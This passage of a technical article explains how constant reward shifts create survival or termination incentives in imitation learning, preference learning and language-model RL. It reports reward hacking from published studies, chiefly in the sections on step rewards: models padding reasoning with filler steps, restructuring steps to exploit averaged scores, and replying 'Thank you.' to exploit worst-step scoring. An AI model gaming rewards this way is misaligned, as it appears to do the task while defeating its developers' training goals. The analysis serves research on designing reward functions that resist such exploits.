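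Once the program handles absorbing states, the best reward formula depends on the demonstrations. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, the AIRL reward was best in every task with demonstrations from a trained agent, and log D was only slightly worse. With human demonstrations of opening a door and hammering a nail, −log(1 − D) was best. A survival incentive can't explain this, because the agent's episodes in these two tasks always lasted 200 steps. The human demonstrators could stop when they thought they had finished, and some took longer than 200 steps, so the agent couldn't match their behaviour exactly. Orsini and colleagues suggest that −log(1 − D) works better here because it is based on a bounded measure of the difference between the agent's behaviour and the expert's, while the measure behind the AIRL reward can become infinite if the agent does something the expert never does.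 They caution that two tasks are too few for a general conclusion.

### Choosing the sign on purpose

Recent robotics work uses both kinds of remedy. *RAPID* (2025), which trains a drone to navigate at high speed from camera images, uses LS-IQ and its treatment of absorbing states. This treatment is well suited to drones because a crash ends the flight early.

*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes a remedy that needs no absorbing state. It addresses robot manipulation tasks that end on success, where positive learned rewards lead agents to prolong the episode and never complete the task. The method, coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL), first clones the expert's policy. It then rewards an action according to how much more likely the cloned policy is to choose it than a uniformly random policy is. This reward is positive for expert-like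 actions and has no upper limit if the cloned policy can become arbitrarily certain.

CSIL therefore adds a small minimum variance σ² to the cloned policy's predictions, which caps the reward at

−½·log(πσ²/2)

plus a constant that comes from keeping the actions within their allowed range. (Here π is the number 3.14….) With σ² = 0.01, for example, the first term is about 2.08. CSIL then subtracts the maximum from every reward, so that no step has a positive reward and finishing early is always attractive.

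This deliberate reward shift suits tasks in which only success ends the episode. If dropping the object also ended the episode, the shift would have the same drawback as the step penalty in the maze with a pit.

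## Rewards learned from preferences

Preference-based reward learning relies on people often being able to tell which of two attempts went better, even when they can't demonstrate the task or score each step. A person watches two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, a program fits a reward function to many such choices, and an agent then trains on the fitted rewards. The sign of the rewards has to be learned from the data, whereas in imitation learning it came from a chosen formula. Choices between stretches of equal length can't determine that sign.

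### From choices to rewards

Call each stretch a *segment*, and let G₁ and G₂ be the sums of the fitted rewards along two segments. The usual model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

P = 1/(1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)).

Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The program fits the reward function by adjusting the rewards to lower the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to each choice the person made. A model that always assigns 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69.

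Now add c to the reward at every step. If both segments have n steps, both sums rise by cn, and

(G₁ + cn) − (G₂ + cn) = G₁ − G₂.

With discounting, both sums rise by c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which cancels too. Different pairs can have different lengths, as long as the two segments within each pair are equally long. A reward function that gives −1 per step in a maze therefore fits the choices exactly as well as one that gives +1, and collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't distinguish them. Doubling the rewards, by contrast, changes a choice probability of 0.73 to 0.88, so how often people choose each segment is evidence about the scale of the rewards.

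When the lengths differ, the shift changes the gap between the sums by c(n₁ − n₂). Suppose one agent reaches the exit in one step and another takes three. At −1 per step the sums are −1 and −3, and the model predicts that people will prefer the quicker agent with probability 0.88. At +1 per step the sums are 1 and 3, and the probability is 0.12. If people nearly always pick the quicker agent, the data favour the negative reward.

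Without such pairs, some incidental feature of the training program determines the constant. In their 2022 paper on models of human preference, Knox and colleagues list several that earlier researchers had used: normalising the rewards, confining them to a fixed range, or penalising large weights. They object that the papers don't discuss the assumptions about people's aims behind these choices. For example, normalising to an average of zero makes a typical step in the data worth the same as being finished. An agent then has a reason to continue if it behaves better than the data and to stop if it behaves worse, much as with uncorrected reward centring.

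### A delivery van that did worse than random

Knox and colleagues found this problem in human data. In their task, a van on a 10×10 grid gets +50 for reaching its destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Each move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick, and a square may also hold a coin (+1) or a roadblock (−1). They taught the rules to 143 people on Mechanical Turk, describing the rewards as dollars. After they excluded people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, 50 people remained, who had made 1,812 choices between three-step segments.

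In the first 1,437 choices, the two vans in a pair always made the same number of moves before any ending. Knox and colleagues used the summed-reward model to fit a reward function to these choices, then computed the best policy for that function. The policy scored −12.7 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible. The penalty of 50 for hitting a sheep applies only once, so a score that low probably means the van drove around without ever finishing.

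They then collected more choices, including pairs in which one van finished before the other. On the full data, the same model learned nearly optimal behaviour. Removing only the pairs with early endings brought the score back to −12.7.

All segments were kept at three steps by filling the time after an early ending with steps in the absorbing state, where the reward was fixed at zero. A van that arrives on its first move has one ordinary step and two absorbing ones. Shifting the reward by c therefore adds c to its sum but 3c to the sum of a van that is still driving, so the constant no longer cancels when the two segments are compared.

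Setting the reward to zero after an episode ends assumes that people place no value on the time that follows. But if finishing one delivery frees the van for another, the people giving preferences may value that time. Knox and colleagues call their method imperfect for this reason and describe it as a stopgap.

### Judging decisions by regret

Their longer-term proposal replaces the sum of rewards with *regret*, the amount by which a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When moves are reliable, the regret of one step from state s to state s′ is

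V*(s) − [r + γV*(s′)],

where V* is the optimal value. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps, and the segment with less regret is more likely to be chosen, through the same logistic formula. When outcomes are partly random, the model replaces the bracket with the expected value of the action. Buying a lottery ticket then has the same regret whether or not it wins.

In a maze with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, two steps towards the exit and two steps away from it both sum to −2, so the summed-reward model gives each segment a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The regret is 0 for the steps towards the exit and 4 for the steps away, which use up two steps and add two more to the journey. The regret model therefore gives the segment towards the exit a 0.98 probability of being preferred.

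A shift in the rewards now changes the predicted preferences. Suppose an agent right next to the exit can either enter it or step away, with γ = 0.99. At −1 per step, entering has no regret and stepping away has a regret of 1.97, so the model predicts that people will choose entering about 88 per cent of the time. At +1 per step, the best policy is to stay in the maze for ever, so every ordinary state has an optimal value of 100. Stepping away then has no regret, but entering gives up 100 for a single reward of 1, a regret of 99, and its predicted probability falls to about 10⁻⁴³. A few people choosing the exit are therefore enough to rule out the positive reward, even though both segments are one step long.

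Adding a constant c to every reward also leaves regret unchanged in tasks where the shift is harmless. In a task that never ends, the shift raises both V*(s) and the bracket by c/(1 − γ). In an undiscounted task with m steps left whatever the agent does, V*(s) rises by cm and the bracket by c + c(m − 1) = cm. Regret changes only if the agent can affect the episode's length.

Knox and colleagues prove that choices made by regret, if there are infinitely many of them covering every pair of segments, determine the set of optimal policies. Segments with zero regret are the ones made up entirely of optimal actions, and people rank these above all others. Any reward function that reproduces the ranking must therefore agree about which actions are optimal. The summed-reward model has no such guarantee in tasks of variable length. With one-step segments it leaves the discount factor open as well,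 because there is nothing later to discount. (Reward models for language models usually score a whole answer as one such step.)

The theorem is useful only if people choose by regret. On the human data, the regret model predicted held-out choices modestly better than summed rewards did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. A more flexible model, with separate weights for the value of the starting state, the rewards along the way and the value of the final state, reached 0.55. Its weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94, where regret would have −1, 1 and 1, and summed rewards would have 0, 1 and 0. People apparently cared about the value of the van's final state almost as much as about the rewards it earned, but gave the value of its starting state only about half the weight that regret would.

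Knox and colleagues also tested both models on 100 random grids, using artificial choices that followed whichever model was being fitted. These data included early endings, so the missing constant didn't put the summed-reward model at a disadvantage. With 30 choices, the regret model led to nearly optimal behaviour in 83 grids and the summed-reward model in 73. With 3,000 choices, the counts were 96 and 91.

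Using regret adds computation, because the program needs the optimal values for each reward function it considers while fitting. Knox and colleagues approximated these values from a library of policies, which they built from 70 reward functions for the delivery task. They acknowledge that this will be harder in large tasks. The model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when the person choosing isn't an expert.

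### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Most projects still fit summed rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if people choose by regret, these projects instead learn the *optimal advantage*, which is regret with the sign reversed. The formulas for reward and optimal advantage both put a sum over steps inside a logistic function, so the fitting process doesn't show which quantity was learned.

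An exact optimal advantage works well as a reward. The best action in every state gets 0 and every other action gets less, so the best policy stays the same at any discount factor. Shaping the true reward with the ideal potential, the optimal value, produces this same reward. In tests on 100 grids, Q-learning learned faster from a fitted advantage than from the true reward.

But the fitted function is determined only up to a constant, so its maximum in each state needn't be 0. Suppose an agent is five undiscounted steps from a goal, every step gives −1, and a pit beside it ends the episode with −10. From there, the right move has an advantage of 0, a step away has −2 and the pit has −5. Let the fitted function be too high by c everywhere. Used as a reward, it gives

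- 5c for going to the goal;
- −5 + c for jumping into the pit;
- −2 + 2c for each step away and back.

At c = 1.5, every round trip earns 1, so the agent never finishes. At c = −1.5, jumping into the pit returns −6.5 and reaching the goal returns −7.5, so the agent jumps. An agent that takes the action with the highest fitted value in each state makes the right move in both cases. Knox and colleagues recommend acting greedily in this way if one is confident that people choose by regret, since it also avoids the reinforcement learning step.

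Knox and colleagues tested how often the distinction matters in 1,080 runs on 90 grids of at most ten squares. The two uses of the fitted function performed equally well in most runs and differed in 75. The researchers had predicted the direction of the difference from the loops in each grid. If some loop has a positive total under the fitted function, an agent that treats the function as a reward will never end the episode. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always end it. This agent does better than the greedy agent when that behavior suits the task and worse otherwise. The prediction held in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both agents were nearly optimal. Why the loops have positive or negative totals in a given run is still unexplained.

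Adding absorbing-state steps with a reward of zero helps here too, and is better justified than before, because there is nothing to decide after the episode ends and so the true advantage is zero. Suppose one segment has three correct moves, and another has one correct move that reaches the goal, followed by two absorbing steps. Neither contains a mistake, so a person who judges by regret picks each half the time. If the fitted value of a correct move is m, the two sums are 3m and m, which are equal only when m = 0.

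In 30 random grids, including such segments moved the maximum in each state closer to zero at every dataset size (p < 10⁻⁷). Agents that treated the function as a reward did badly without these segments. (The plot captions attribute the improvement to the greedy agents instead, but this conflicts with the main text, and a constant can't affect a greedy agent.) The maximum didn't reach exactly zero, though, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias for or against ending the episode often remains. In a task with long loops, a small error at every step could still add up.

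### Why evaluations use episodes of fixed length

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the best-known early work on the subject, avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes from its tasks. Paul Christiano and colleagues explained that if an episode stops when a robot falls over, the agent can learn something about the task from the stopping rule, and they wanted human feedback to be its only guidance about what to do.

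The documentation for `imitation`, an open-source library of imitation and preference-learning algorithms, quotes this reason and expands on it. An algorithm can solve CartPole or MountainCar by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward, because the designer's stopping rule already contains the rest of the information about the task. As on Hopper, a high score is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm could learn a reward in a task without such a helpful stopping rule.

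Learning a reward for the absorbing state, as Kostrikov and colleagues did, removes an algorithm's built-in bias towards rewards of one sign. But the developers of the imitation library say the information leak remains, and all algorithms can then exploit it equally. Their library therefore raises an error if a user trains its adversarial or preference-based algorithms on a variable-length task, unless the user sets an option to allow it. The check doesn't apply to behavioural cloning, which learns from individual steps. A related project, seals, supplies fixed-length versions of many of the standard simulated-body tasks.

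Fixing the episode length also keeps the undetermined constant from mattering, since a shift then adds the same amount to every episode's return. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the practice is so common, although they know of no earlier paper that gives this justification.

Fixed-length episodes slow training, and they also fail to represent the many real tasks that end when the work is done. A delivery van should stop once it has delivered its parcel, but a test in which every episode lasts 1,000 steps can't show whether it would.

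Extending the episode past the goal means that the reward after the goal must also be learned. If people rarely see segments from that period, the fitted reward there is a guess. When the guess is lower than the reward for waiting beside the goal, the agent will wait instead of finishing, even though every episode has the same length. If the designer later deploys the agent in a version that ends at the goal and trains it further there on the same fitted reward, adding a constant to that reward can again change the agent's behavior.

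The developers of imitation allow some exceptions to fixed-length episodes, including tasks with a trivial stopping rule and a complicated aim. For example, a robot hand might have to solve a Rubik's cube without the robot falling over, and knowing that falling is bad reveals very little about how to solve the cube. Even then, the developers ask researchers to disclose the stopping rule prominently. The case for fixed lengths is strong when measuring how well an algorithm learns a reward, but much weaker when measuring whether the resulting agent will do a job that has an end.

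### What each kind of data leaves open

The missing constant is one example of a general ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, works out which reward functions remain possible after infinitely many observations of various kinds. Their main results, leaving aside the rewards for transitions that can never occur, are:

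| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with a potential of 0 at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | The same, and positive scaling |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | None |
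| Noiseless comparisons of segments of any length | Positive scaling, and in some tasks other changes that keep the order of the rewards and keep zero at zero |
| A demonstrator who takes better actions more often | Any potential-based shaping, and changes that keep the average reward of each action |
| A demonstrator who takes all the optimal actions and no others | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

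"Noisy" here means that choices follow the logistic model exactly. The errors are informative because their frequency depends on how far apart the two sums of reward are. Without errors, choices reveal only which sum is larger. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky one is equally likely to give −10 or a positive reward x. People who never err will rank x above 0 and 0 above −10 whether x is 9 or 11, but the risky action is worth taking only if x is above 10.

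The fourth row is compatible with the cancellation of constants because Skalse and colleagues let people compare segments of different lengths, including a single step against an empty segment. The empty segment has a sum of zero, so the share of people who prefer the step reveals its reward, including the sign. Requiring equal lengths rules out these comparisons. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of restricting segment lengths to future work.

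In a task without terminal states, a reward shift is shaping with a constant potential. The starting states all have the same potential, so by the second row even comparisons of whole trajectories can't detect the shift. In a task with a terminal state, that state's potential must be zero. A plain shift lacks the terminal correction this requires, so it generally isn't shaping, and comparisons of whole trajectories of different lengths can detect it.

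Fixed-length episodes fit the same scheme even though they end. Give a state with m steps left the potential

Φ = −c(1 − γ^m)/(1 − γ),

which is zero when no steps are left. Moving from m steps left to m − 1 then adds exactly c, including on the last step. A reward shift is therefore a case of potential-based shaping whenever the current state determines how many steps remain. In a maze it doesn't, because the number depends on where the agent goes next.

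Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues find that most of these sources, though not noiseless comparisons, are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. But they also prove that when rewards may depend on the next state, data that reveal no more than the value of each action can leave an action's reward completely undetermined in a new environment where that action leads to a different state. Ending episodes at the goal is such a change if they continued past it during training.

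All of this assumes that the model of the person is right. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) considers demonstrators who weight a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), which fits human behaviour better than powers of γ do. Such people can change their minds about when to stop. For example, suppose that buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home, which ends the episode, is worth 0, so the person goes home. Skalse and Abate conclude that watching people who discount in this way generally can't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the right policy.

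### Does EPIC notice a shift?

Researchers who have learned a reward function often want to compare it with the true one without training an agent on each. Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance for this purpose, EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021). It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the states S and S′ and the action A are drawn at random from fixed distributions. This removes the effect of potential-based shaping. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

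Adding c to every reward changes the adjusted reward by c + γc − c − γc = 0, so the EPIC distance between a reward function and its shifted copy is zero. This is correct if the task never ends or if the absorbing state's reward shifts along with the others, but incorrect if the program stops giving rewards once the agent reaches the goal.

The error comes from the formula's inputs. If the reward functions for the maze with −1 per step and the one with +1 cover only ordinary steps, both adjusted rewards are zero everywhere and can't be distinguished. If they also cover the absorbing state, with a reward of zero in both, the second reward function is exactly the first with its sign reversed, so the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1, the largest possible. The sample must therefore contain some transitions into the absorbing state. A sample taken only from the middle of episodes would again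 fail to distinguish an agent that heads for the exit from one that avoids it forever.

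## Step rewards and stopping in language models

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, using either rewards learned from preferences or an automatic check of the final answer. Because the model decides when to stop writing, a constant added to the reward for every step could affect the length of its answers. Most training programs avoid this by giving one reward per answer.

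### An answer as an episode

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a Markov decision process. The state is the question plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text with that token added, so the transition is deterministic. The episode ends when the model writes an end-of-text token or reaches its token limit.

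Other researchers treat a whole reasoning step, such as a paragraph of a calculation, as one action. Training often uses no discounting, so adding a constant c to the reward for every step adds cK to the return of a K-step answer.

### One score for the whole answer

The simplest reward for text is a single score on the last token, with zero for every earlier token. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses this arrangement even for an agent that takes many turns. Adding c to the score adds c to the return of every answer, regardless of length. As in utility theory, adding the same constant to every outcome doesn't change which policy is best, so scoring right answers 1 and wrong answers 0 leads to the same best policy as scoring them 0 and −1.

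A popular training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), removes the constant altogether. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes it, the program samples a group of answers to each question and gives every token of answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

If two of four answers are right, the scores 1, 1, 0 and 0 become advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Adding 5 to every score also raises the mean by 5, so the advantages don't change.

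Shifting the scores by a constant can still matter if some answers receive a fixed reward instead of a score. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces an OpenAI project on summarising forum posts, gives −1 to any summary without an end-of-text token. The reward model was trained to score only that token, so its score for an unfinished summary is not meaningful. Subtracting a large constant from the scores but not from the −1 would give unfinished summaries the highest reward, much as shifting only the rewards for living changed whether AIXI would seek or avoid death.

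The project sets the constant so that human-written summaries score zero on average. An unfinished summary therefore scores below the average human one, but not below every finished one. In one printed example, the human summary scored −1.66 and the summary from the model before reinforcement learning scored −3.42, both lower than an unfinished summary would have scored. The summary from the fully trained model scored 2.87, so the problem probably occurs only on hard posts and early in training.

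### A score for every step

A learner can't tell from a single final score which part of a long answer went wrong. A *process reward model* instead scores each reasoning step, usually for correctness. If the program adds up these scores, the learner has the same incentives to stop early or keep going as in the maze.

Subtracting an average no longer removes the problem when each step has its own score. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that normalises step scores and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Suppose one answer has three steps that each score 0.9 and another has six steps that each score 0.5. The average step score is 0.633, and subtracting it leaves totals of +0.8 and −0.8. If the better answer had three more steps at 0.9, the average would be 0.7 and the totals would be +1.2 and −1.2. The padding raises the better answer's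 total by half, although no step has improved. An answer with below-average steps would gain by stopping sooner. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change either conclusion here. The subtracted average is itself a reward shift, as in uncorrected reward centring.

### Models that repeated trivial steps

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested step scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with a reward for the correct final answer plus the sum of scores from a process reward model. The number of steps and the length of the answers rose sharply. Many of the added steps were a single word or an emoji.

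In one printed answer, five useful steps score between 0.93 and 0.98, and later filler steps, made up of words such as "ready" and "nothing", score about 0.12. The reward model scores the filler far below the useful steps, but still above the zero that the language model gets for stopping. The answer's total return was 146.42, and no step can score more than 1, so the language model must have written at least 147 steps.

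The accuracies on MATH, when the model always wrote its most probable next token, were:

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.90% |
| Correct final answer only | 30.58% |
| Plus one learned score for the whole answer | 30.57% |
| Plus step scores (after 1 epoch) | 11.16% |
| Plus normalised step scores (after 2 epochs) | 29.66% |
| Plus normalised step scores (after 5 epochs) | 12.36% |
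| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Plus step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The other trained models had five epochs, or passes through the training questions. The learned score for the whole answer neither helped nor hurt, and it didn't lengthen the answers, so a learned reward alone isn't enough to cause the padding.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports the same failure. With two kinds of step-level reward model, reward rose quickly while the output became repetitive and accuracy fell.

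### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues' first repair, *Clip*, replaces each step score r with

min(r − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. A step that scores above η gets zero and any other step gets a negative reward. Take the five useful steps from the printed answer, which total 4.78, and add three filler steps with scores of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. The raw total rises to 5.23. With η = 0.5, the useful steps total 0 and the filler lowers this to −1.05. An extra step can never raise the total, so the survival incentive is gone.

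Clip may create a termination incentive. Gao and colleagues weight a correct answer at 5. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard problem and would lose 2 on weak steps. Its expected reward for trying is 0.1 × 5 − 2 = −1.5, so a short answer without a weak step would score higher. Gao and colleagues don't describe any model giving up like this, and accuracy with Clip was close to that of the model trained on final answers alone.

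The second repair, *Delta*, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no step reward and the one before it keeps its full score. In an answer of K steps, with K at least 2, the total is

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + r_(K−1) = r₁.

The sum telescopes, as in potential-based shaping, leaving only the first step's score. Filler steps therefore add nothing to the total, and adding a constant to every score changes the total by just that constant, however many steps there are.

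A learning algorithm, though, credits each step only with the rewards from that step onwards, not with the total. Under Delta, these rewards add up to the step's own score, or to zero for the last step. Another filler step therefore gets credit of 0.12, while finishing gets 0, even though the total is the same. Applying Clip first removes this small bonus, because no clipped score is positive. This may be why the combination did best, but a lead of 0.76 points over Delta alone is weak evidence.

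Gao and colleagues then tested the combination on six models. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, it changed MATH accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 points when the models always chose the most probable token, and raised it by 0.4 to 1.8 points when they sampled tokens. The repairs stop step scores from ruining the model, but the scores then improve accuracy only slightly.

### Averages and penalties are easy to exploit

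Two simpler repairs are to divide the total reward by the number of steps or to subtract a fixed penalty from each step. Gao and colleagues tested both by repeating the last sentence of correct solutions. With enough repetitions, the padded solution received a higher return than the original under either rule. A penalty works only if it exceeds the score for padding, and an average still rises when the padding scores higher than the rest of the answer.

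These weaknesses also appear in training. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when 40 per cent of the reward was the average step score, models split simple operations into many tiny steps, which raised the fraction marked correct. Under another rule, which divided the rewards by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step to get a perfect 1/1. Averaging stops a reward shift from growing with length, since adding c to every step's reward raises the average by c for any number of steps, but the model can still choose how to divide its solution into steps.

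### Scoring an answer by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum of the step scores with their minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets credit equal to the worst score, and later steps get zero. To fit this into ordinary training code, which adds rewards up, they multiply each score rᵢ by the weight

wᵢ = e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−r_K/T)).

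The weights sum to 1, and with a small T nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. Adding c to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the weights stay the same. The total therefore rises by exactly c, which means a reward shift is again added once per answer.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The original model scored 39.5. With summed step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the average had fallen to around 30. With the minimum step score, the best saved model reached 49.3, about the same as the 48.3 from rewarding correct final answers. Combining the minimum step score with a final-answer reward on a tenth of the problems gave 53.3.

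Most of that last gain comes from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems, where the combined method scored 82.5 and the other two scored 60.0. Without AMC23, the three averages lie between 45.3 and 46.0. The evidence that the minimum prevents an early collapse is much stronger than the evidence that combining the rewards produces a better model.

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which training on step scores went wrong.

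- With summed scores, the model learned to plan without solving. Planning steps scored well and wrong calculations scored below zero, so it could collect the positive rewards and stop before the negative ones.
- With the wrong baseline, the model learned to write everything as one step. The program had subtracted the average step reward of the other answers from each step, so among answers with equal totals, those with more steps lost more.
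- With the minimum and no final-answer reward, the model eventually answered "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing.

The single-step failure directly demonstrates how a per-step reward shift can create a termination incentive. If the subtracted average is 0.25, a two-step answer loses 0.5 and an eight-step answer loses 2. The program counted steps by blank lines, so the model stopped writing blank lines and produced one enormous step instead of shortening its text. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a baseline that doesn't grow with the number of steps.

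The empty answers have a different cause. The reward model scores each step without access to later ones, so it can give a high score to a polite opening that turns out to be the whole answer. Using the lowest step score as the score for the whole answer strengthens the incentive to stop there, because another step can only leave the minimum unchanged or lower it. This failure appeared at training step 270 in the main run, and Cheng and colleagues saw it in every experiment that relied on step scores alone. Rewarding correct final answers on some problems greatly reduced it, because an empty reply such as "Thank you." never earns that reward.

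### Penalties on every token

Training on a learned reward model usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* gives this penalty at every token. If the model being trained gives its chosen token probability p and the reference model gives it q, the reward is

−β·log(p/q), with β = 0.05.

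A token with p = 0.5 and q = 0.25 lowers the reward by about 0.035, and one with the two probabilities reversed raises it by the same amount. Averaged over the model's own choices, log(p/q) is never negative, so on average the total penalty grows or stays the same as the model writes more. *Don't throw away your value model!* reports that some programs set any negative value of the term to zero, so that it can never raise the reward.

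This creates a weaker termination incentive than a constant penalty does, because tokens on which the two models agree incur no penalty, and stopping early is itself a departure from the reference model. If the reference model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.001 at some point, always stopping there incurs a penalty of 0.05 × log 1000, or about 0.35. In the summarisation project, models trained with the penalty generally wrote longer summaries than before. The reward model's preferences also changed the summaries, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, but it does show that any incentive to write short summaries wasn't dominant.

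GRPO normally puts the KL penalty in the loss rather than in the rewards (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), so the penalty doesn't enter the returns. Liu and colleagues leave it out, because a program that checks answers stays accurate however far the model drifts.

### Whitening that keeps the mean

To whiten the token rewards, the code in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* subtracts the mean μ, divides by the standard deviation σ and then adds μ back. This looks like a precaution against a reward shift, but the result is

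(r − μ)/σ + μ = r/σ + μ(1 − 1/σ).

The second term is the same constant for every token and is zero only if μ = 0 or σ = 1. Rescaling alone would not use the mean.

For example, suppose every answer has 50 tokens, with a score of 4 on the last and zero on the rest. The mean is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.56, so whitening adds about −0.063 to each token's reward. On the original scale, that is a penalty of 0.035 per token, or 1.76 over the answer, against a score of 4. If the mean were negative and the standard deviation the same, the constant would be positive and would reward longer answers.

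In the project's experiments, whitening made summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the judge rated models with and without whitening about the same. These results fit a termination incentive, but nobody has shown that the leftover constant caused them. Whitening also rescales the score relative to the learning algorithm's fixed settings, which could change the length too.

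### Rewards and penalties for length itself

Some designers reward length directly. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about charts, rewarded longer reasoning. In some runs the model padded its reasoning with line breaks or repeated the same step, and training sometimes never recovered. To fix this, *Chart-RVR* gave half the reward from 100 tokens and the full reward only above a higher threshold, so that the model lengthened its answers gradually.

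Penalties for excessive length often have a threshold too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that change the reward only once an answer passes a length limit. Below the limit, extra tokens don't reduce the reward, so a model has no reason to abandon a problem early to save tokens. A penalty on every token would give it a reason whenever the penalty for the remaining tokens exceeded the expected gain from solving the problem.

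### A length effect in the loss

Answers can also grow longer for a reason unrelated to any constant in the reward. Liu and colleagues trace this growth to the GRPO loss, the quantity that training minimises. GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length, so each token's update is scaled by A/L, where A is the answer's advantage and L is its length in tokens.

For a correct answer with an advantage of 1, the push is 0.01 per token at 100 tokens and 0.001 at 1,000, so training favours short correct answers. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, the pushes at the same lengths are −0.01 and −0.001. Training penalises each token of a long wrong answer less, so wrong answers tend to become longer.

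A reward shift would push correct and wrong answers in the same direction. It would also cancel out in GRPO, which subtracts the group average from each answer's single score. The two effects therefore need different fixes. Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed number of tokens. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of such techniques, describes DAPO, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that tokens in long and short answers count equally.

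Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answers got longer under both methods as the reward improved, but under GRPO they kept getting longer after the improvement had slowed. On the test problems, wrong answers were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO. GRPO's division by answer length therefore probably causes some of the growth that researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although the published PPO formula doesn't contain it.

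The bias doesn't explain every GRPO result. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only wrong ones, and the performance trends stayed the same after switching to Liu and colleagues' version of GRPO.

### Agents that take turns with tools

A language model can also act as an agent that calls tools, such as a search engine, and reads the result before its next turn. Designers often reward each turn, which makes a turn comparable to a step in the maze.

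*Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) gives +0.1 for a successful tool call, −0.1 for a failed one and −0.2 for a badly formatted or invented one. Calling a "Finish" tool earns 0.2, while reaching the limit of five turns without calling it brings a penalty of 0.5. Solving the task earns another 1. An agent that could solve the task with one call and then finish would earn 1.3, but making three needless successful calls before finishing would raise this to 1.6. The turn limit keeps this survival incentive small, and the penalty makes finishing on the last turn better than making another call. The stated purpose of these terminal rewards is to prevent endless loops and encourage concise solutions.

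The same rule gives a weak agent an incentive to terminate. Ignoring formatting errors, a call that succeeds less than half the time has a negative expected reward, so the agent does better to finish at once unless the call makes a solution more likely. Both incentives follow from the arithmetic and are not measured effects.

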